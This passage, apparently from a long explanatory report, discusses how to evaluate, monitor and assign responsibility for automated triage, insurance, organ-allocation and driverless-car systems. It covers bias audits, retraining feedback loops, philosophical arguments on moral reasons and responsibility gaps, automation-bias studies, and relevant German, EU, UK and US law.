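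NHS England's main evidence for the tool is a trial at one GP practice in Sussex, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29 per cent and patients stayed about as satisfied as before. Shorter queues are worth having, but they don't show that the tool triages patients correctly, because the queue would also shrink if it wrongly told ill people to look after themselves.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four studies that had tested such tools prospectively on real patients. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, so the results may not apply to newer AI. The tools rated between 2 and 17.2 per cent of cases as less urgent than they were. None of the studies compared accuracy between social groups or measured harm directly.

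Claims that a triage tool is "safe" also need careful reading. In a Finnish study of 877 assessments, researchers classed 97.6 per cent as safe, although the tool chose the same urgency level as the nurse in only 53.7 per cent. In a Canadian study, a tool recognised all ten emergencies, but a tool that recognised only 74 per cent of emergencies would still get ten out of ten by chance about one time in 20.

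The NHS would therefore have to follow the people the tool sends away from a doctor, using linked records to see who needs emergency care or receives a serious diagnosis in the following weeks. It would need the same figures for people who phone, because receptionists and nurses make mistakes too. Clinicians could also reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's advice. *AI Triage in Primary Care* warns that accuracy may vary with age, ethnicity, language and digital access, so the NHS would have to break down all these results by group.

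The first year may produce too few cases for that. Suppose the tool sends 30,000 requests to pharmacies or self-care, and one in 1,000 of them, or 30 in total, comes from someone who needed a doctor that day. A group that makes up 3 per cent of the requests would account for about one of those 30, or about three if its risk were three times as high. The NHS could recruit extra practices that serve such groups, or wait for more data before extending the tool to everyone.

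### A monitoring procedure

A hospital or insurer could monitor any of these systems with the same basic procedure:

1. For every case, log the software's version, its inputs and its recommendation, then the human decision, any reason for an override, and what happened to the patient. Count requests that are still waiting, because a refusal rate leaves them out.
2. Compare groups of patients with equal need, and do so separately for the software's recommendation and the final decision. Measure need by illness, because cost hid the bias in the US software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.
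3. Review every denial that a patient overturns on appeal, and a random sample of those that nobody appealed.
4. Before retraining the software, check how its own past recommendations have shaped the new records.

The log has to separate the software from the staff because either can treat groups unequally. In this invented example, each group contains 500 critically ill patients:

| | Group A | Group B |
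|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged, and the nurse agreed | 380 | 340 |
| Not flagged, but the nurse spotted them | 60 | 30 |
| Finally rated urgent | 440 (88%) | 370 (74%) |

The software finds 80 per cent of each group, so auditing it alone would reveal nothing wrong. The difference comes from the nurses, who in group B override more correct warnings and identify fewer of the patients the software missed. Reviewing the overrides might help, but retraining the software would not. If the software is a language model, the log should also keep the exact text it received, since a label such as "frequent visitor" can change its output.

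Monitoring appeals is not enough without the random sample, because patients who appeal are not typical. In the example of the careless contractor, 40 of 50 appeals succeeded. This could mean that 80 per cent of all denials were wrong, or only that the patients with the strongest cases appealed. If independent doctors reviewed 200 of the 950 denials that nobody appealed and judged 40 of them wrong, the estimate for all 950 would be 190. Adding the 40 successful appeals would give an estimated 230 wrongful denials, or 23 per cent of all denials.

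### When past decisions become training data

Jeremiah Hinson, who helped develop the Yale triage software, told ED Management in 2024 that an algorithm trained on decisions favouring one racial group will probably "make similarly biased decisions". Using the software can worsen the bias, because its recommendations influence the next set of records.

Suppose that equal numbers of patients need 10, 20 and 30 days of rehabilitation, and that software trained on their stays predicts the average, 20 days, for everyone. The insurer stops paying on day 20, and patients leave when the payments stop. The new records show stays of 10, 20 and 20 days. Retrained on these, the software predicts 16.7 days. If the insurer keeps using the prediction as a limit, each new prediction *m* follows from the last:

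*m*(next) = (10 + 2*m*) / 3.

The next two predictions are 14.4 and 13.0 days, and later ones keep falling towards 10, although no patient's needs have changed. Each version predicts the average recorded stay accurately, so checking it against the latest records would not reveal the problem. There is no public evidence that this happened with nH Predict, but any insurer that retrains a model on stays it has cut short runs the same risk.

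One remedy is to train on a measure of need that the insurer's decision does not affect, such as a therapist's judgment of whether the patient can safely climb stairs. Developers can also leave out stays that ended because payment stopped, or treat the lengths of those stays as minimums, since a patient who left on day 20 for that reason needed at least 20 days.

When an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had paid. To find out, it could approve a random share of the borderline requests it would otherwise refuse, and compare those patients with those whose requests it still refuses. This is easier to defend than refusing people at random, because no patient gets less than the existing rule would give them. It would cost the insurer some money, and doctors would still need to tell patients about the risks of a treatment that might not help.

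## Deciding what to delegate and who answers for it

Testing and monitoring show how well a system chooses. Some philosophers think that even excellent results would not settle whether it should make those choices at all, because whoever makes a life-and-death choice should do so for moral reasons, which a machine does not have.

### Choosing for a moral reason

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons in 2015. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) examines the first half of their argument, which is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could write that judgement down as a complete set of rules. They argue that nobody can, because even subtle rules will sometimes look wrong when applied mechanically. The commentary's reply is that software can learn patterns from examples without anyone stating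 a rule. Language models have since strengthened this reply, because they can discuss moral cases that no programmer anticipated.

The second half of the argument is harder to answer, because it applies even if the machine chooses well. A soldier might obey every law of war but be incapable of caring whether anyone lives or dies. Most people would object to an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose, even if they made no more mistakes than others. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like such a soldier because it cannot act for the reasons that make an action right. They think there is always a strong reason against using one, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

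The obvious reply is that outcomes matter most to the people affected. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, with a machine that picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the soldier makes 150 more mistakes, and his better motives would be little comfort to the people he hit. Real soldiers also act from anger or prejudice, and *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a machine incapable of acting for a wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably act for the right one but might not.

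Another reply is that the moral reasons belong to the designers. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, describe an imaginary coffee machine that chooses for itself whom to serve, and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, yet its behaviour is discriminatory. They think its designers should restrict what it can do so that it does as little harm as possible, and that nobody needs to give it a conscience.

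A driving case supports both replies. Suppose a car travelling at 14 metres per second rounds a bend and a cyclist is lying in the road 15 metres ahead. A human driver who takes a second to react has 1 metre left in which to brake, and hits the cyclist at about 13.5 metres per second. Software that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes equally hard, at 7 metres per second squared, hits the cyclist at about 5 metres per second. The human driver had no time to think about what anyone owes a cyclist, so handing the manoeuvre to software loses very little moral reasoning and may save a life. The engineers who decided how fast the car should take blind bends had time to consider that question.

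The objection has more force in liver allocation, because a surgeon has time to consider reasons the formula leaves out, such as a patient's unbearable itching. But a surgeon knows only some of the patients on a national list and may favour their own patients. A committee can choose its reasons in public and have software apply them to everyone.

That defence works only if the committee's reasons determine who gets the liver. In the original UK score, a modelling fault moved patients with cancer down the list. No designer had intended this, so nobody's moral reasons explained the ranking. The moral-reasons objection is therefore weak against machines in general but strong against a machine whose choices do not follow from anything its designers intended.

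### The responsibility gap

Delegating a choice to a machine can also make it unclear whom to blame for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines make this problem permanent. It is fair to blame people only for what they could control. With an ordinary machine, the operator has control and answers for the result as long as the machine does what its manual describes. If it doesn't, the manufacturer answers for the result. When a machine rewrites its own rules while working, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do, so this way of assigning blame fails.

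One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. Its programmers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it gives more false alarms. If it wrongly diagnoses a healthy person with cancer, the programmers did their best and there was no doctor to overrule it. Requiring an expert to check each result would rule out using the program in the places it was made for. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. He told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

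His argument fits machines that keep learning while in use better than it fits most systems in driving and organ allocation. An allocation formula stays the same until a board changes it, and a car company chooses when to release new software. A company also doesn't need to predict each crash to answer for the total. Waymo can use its past crash rate to estimate roughly how many injury crashes its fleet will have next month, and people can fairly ask the company whether the number could be lower and who is likely to be hurt.

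*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides participants in the debate into fatalists, who think the gap can't be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. Between them are philosophers who want people to take on responsibility for putting things right even when they were not at fault, as a dog owner might after their dog bites someone.

Both camps tend to treat responsibility as a single thing, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps in it. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the person it harmed, nobody who answers to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the harm beforehand. One gap can exist without the others. The UK liver score is a fixed formula with known developers, so it was possible to assign blame, but the health service did not explain the score to Sarah Meredith when she asked.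 Better prediction would not have closed that gap, because the health service needed to be willing to explain the score.

### Blame for the nearest human

In practice, someone usually gets blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns that it tends to be whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person had little control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

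Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people's decisions had made the wrong action look right.

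The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe only partly fits this pattern. Uber's operator was not watching the road, so she was at fault in a way the Three Mile Island operators were not. But Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Despite her guilt, this division of blame was unfair, because the people who designed the job had more control over whether such a crash would happen.

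A nurse who accepts a triage program's advice, or a doctor who signs off an insurer's refusal, could end up in the same position. Before naming a human as the safeguard, a hospital should ask whether that person has enough time and information to reach a different decision. Someone who lacks either can't act as a safeguard and would only take the blame for a bad decision.

### Meaningful human control

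A better arrangement would give people the kind of control that makes it fair to hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing. Neither condition requires a human to press a button, and they point out that someone who does so by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little control.

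Tracking means that the system responds to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, and would still respond if the facts were different. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Let *C* mean that a child is in the road and *D* that the system detects a child, and read □→ as "if this were so, that would be so". Tracking the child requires both

*C* □→ *D* and ¬*C* □→ ¬*D*.

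Good results are not enough, because a system can reach them for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly. Researchers found that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. No real system tracks the relevant reasons perfectly, so somebody also has to decide how reliable it must be.

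Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. There is a gap if the programmers know the system's limits but think its users are responsible for it, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink.

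Tracing therefore doesn't require anyone to intervene in a split-second manoeuvre. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from collisions, and pilots normally defer to these in an emergency. If the system fails, responsibility depends on whether the pilot checked it properly before take-off and whether the engineers made such a check possible. A driverless car can also meet the tracing condition if an engineer or manager who knows its limits approves its release. Uber's test car probably didn't meet it, because the engineers knew that the software would delay braking but relied on the operator to compensate, while the operator relied on the car.

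Tracking is the harder condition to meet in a fast manoeuvre, because nobody can correct a mistake while it is happening. Uber's software did not track that Herzberg was crossing the road, and the Cruise car did not track the pedestrian underneath it. One remedy is to change the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if it drove in separate lanes.

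A hospital queue allows time for checking, so the tracking and tracing conditions should both be easier to meet. An assessor can check tracking with a counterfactual test, which the original UK liver score would have failed. Tracing is easiest where a named body votes on published weights, as happens with lung allocation in the United States. Tracing is harder if a hospital buys a predictor whose developers won't disclose what it was trained to predict, because the staff who answer to patients may not understand it.

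Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has full control of it. Likewise, a transplant board could understand its formula perfectly and still choose unjust weights, but patients would at least know whom to challenge.

### What people will accept

Patients and road users may care less about these conditions than about whether a machine is involved at all. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies covering driving, medicine, law and the military. Participants generally preferred that a human decide, even when they knew the machine's choice had turned out well. Bigman and Gray attributed this partly to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Participants were more accepting of a machine that only advised a human.

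More recent work suggests that the machine's role matters as well as its nature. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which the task was to uphold a rule that someone else had made. Participants rated AI above humans. They assumed that AI had no hidden motives, whereas a human might bend the rule for personal gain.

These findings are compatible, because people seem to dislike a machine that weighs lives but to like one that can't be bribed. A transplant service could therefore expect more trust if it said that its score applies a published rule. That description would be honest if the score came from a formula whose weights a board had debated, but misleading if it came from a trained predictor, which may rank patients by patterns that nobody approved. The 2026 studies also concerned consumers' opinions of organisations,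 which may be a poor guide to how patients feel when a liver goes to someone else. And public approval does not make a choice permissible, as Harris argued about surveys of driving dilemmas.

### Whether reviewers correct bad advice

Since people prefer a machine that only advises, safety depends on whether the human notices bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 US clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Some then received advice from software that was deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When the software also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had supposedly relied on, many of them irrelevant,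 accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

The form of a machine's advice can affect what people decide. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam and colleagues asked clinicians and members of the public whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their choices showed no bias by race or religion. When biased software recommended calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men, participants followed the recommendation. When the same software only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. These were written scenarios rather than real emergencies, but the results suggest that software should report what it has found without recommending an action.

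Even a careful reviewer can make results worse. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of the errors fixes 15. If the reviewer also overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, that creates 19 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to 54. Review may still be worthwhile if the 15 corrected errors were far more dangerous than the 19 new ones. But the more accurate the software becomes, the harder it is for a human to improve on it by checking every case.

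### What the law requires in December 2026

German law is the most explicit about driving dilemmas. Its background is a code from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed. The code puts human life above animals and property, and forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical condition when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it says general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Finally, it forbids sacrificing people who did not create the risk for those who did.

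The commission doubted that anyone could program a choice between two lives in a way that was beyond ethical criticism. A court can look back at the circumstances and find that a driver who killed one person to save several acted unlawfully but was not to blame, whereas a programmer has to write a general rule before any accident happens.

Parliament put part of the code into the road traffic law. The current text, Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), last amended in May 2026, requires driverless cars to have a system for avoiding accidents. If the car cannot avoid endangering someone's life, the system may not use personal characteristics to weigh whose life to endanger. The clause does not mention numbers, so it leaves open whether a car may endanger one person to spare five. It also covers only how the system weighs lives, so a car could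 comply and still fail to detect children more often than adults.

The same law divides responsibility. The manufacturer must assess the car's risks and formally declare that it meets the technical requirements. The keeper, usually the operating company, must maintain the car and store data such as its speed and position after crashes, near-crashes and unplanned swerves. People with a claim after an accident can demand the relevant data. A technical supervisor must be able to switch the driving system off and approve unusual manoeuvres, but need not watch the car constantly. The car must refuse any instruction that would endanger someone.

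The supervisor must be a human being. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German industry association Bitkom, asks for companies to be eligible too. This would make it less likely that one employee is blamed for a badly designed control room. But a company can understand a car's limits only through the people who work for it, so the law would still need to require that at least one of them understands those limits.

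Other European bodies have been more cautious. France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2022) discussed unavoidable accidents but made no specific recommendation. The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by an independent expert group, makes non-binding recommendations on safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. The group advised treating dilemmas as a matter of distributing risk fairly, and wanted cars to help redress the greater danger pedestrians and cyclists face.

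The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes software for emergency patient triage as high-risk. Providers will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, log its operation and design it so that staff can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act does not name organ allocation, though a public authority's allocation score might fall under a separate entry on eligibility for healthcare. New EU product liability rules will apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They count software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. That should help victims even where nobody can be blamed because of the responsibility gap.

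The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than being safer than the average driver, so Waymo's comparison with average drivers would not by itself show that its cars met it. The Act also makes a company answerable for how an authorised car drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

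In the United States, a federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A provider that searched only for tools that use race would miss the cost-predicting software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which was biased against Black patients although race was not an input. The general ban still applies to a tool like that.

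### Four ways to delegate

Within these laws, a designer can let the system decide, have it advise a person, draw lots between equal candidates, or refer the case to someone.

Letting a machine decide is the only realistic option for a manoeuvre that takes less than a second. It also suits choices that must be consistent across thousands of cases, such as the order of a national waiting list. It is easiest to defend when the system's decisions follow the reasons its designers settled on and a named person has approved its release. A known fault that persists makes it hardest to defend, which is why US regulators are asking whether Waymo's software update fixed how its cars behave around stopped school buses.

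Software is better suited to advising than deciding when a person on the spot has information the software lacks. For example, a triage nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating. The experiments on biased advice suggest that it is better to show the nurse a specific risk, such as a high chance of needing intensive care, than to tell the nurse what to do.

Lotteries are underused in organ allocation. Suppose a score predicts that one patient would gain 700 days from a liver and another 690, and each prediction has a standard error of 100 days. If the errors are independent, the chance that the first patient would actually gain more is only about 53 per cent. Always choosing the patient with the higher score treats a nearly even chance as a certainty, and if the ten-day difference comes from age, the same age group will lose in every close case. A lottery would reduce the predicted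 benefit by an average of 5 days per liver. The service would have to decide in advance how close two scores must be to count as equal, and patients just outside that range would complain. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for choosing to do so.

Drawing lots makes less sense on the road, because other people need to predict what a car will do. A car that sometimes swerved and sometimes braked in the same situation would be harder to avoid and to test. Braking in its own lane is a better default when the risks are equal.

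Referring a case to a person is worth the delay when the case is unlike those the software was developed to handle, or when somebody could obtain missing information, such as a blood test result. Referral works only if it is rare enough for that person to study each case. A transplant doctor has time to telephone the patient, but a remote supervisor cannot respond in time to a collision one second away, so a driverless car must also be able to stop safely without waiting for an answer.
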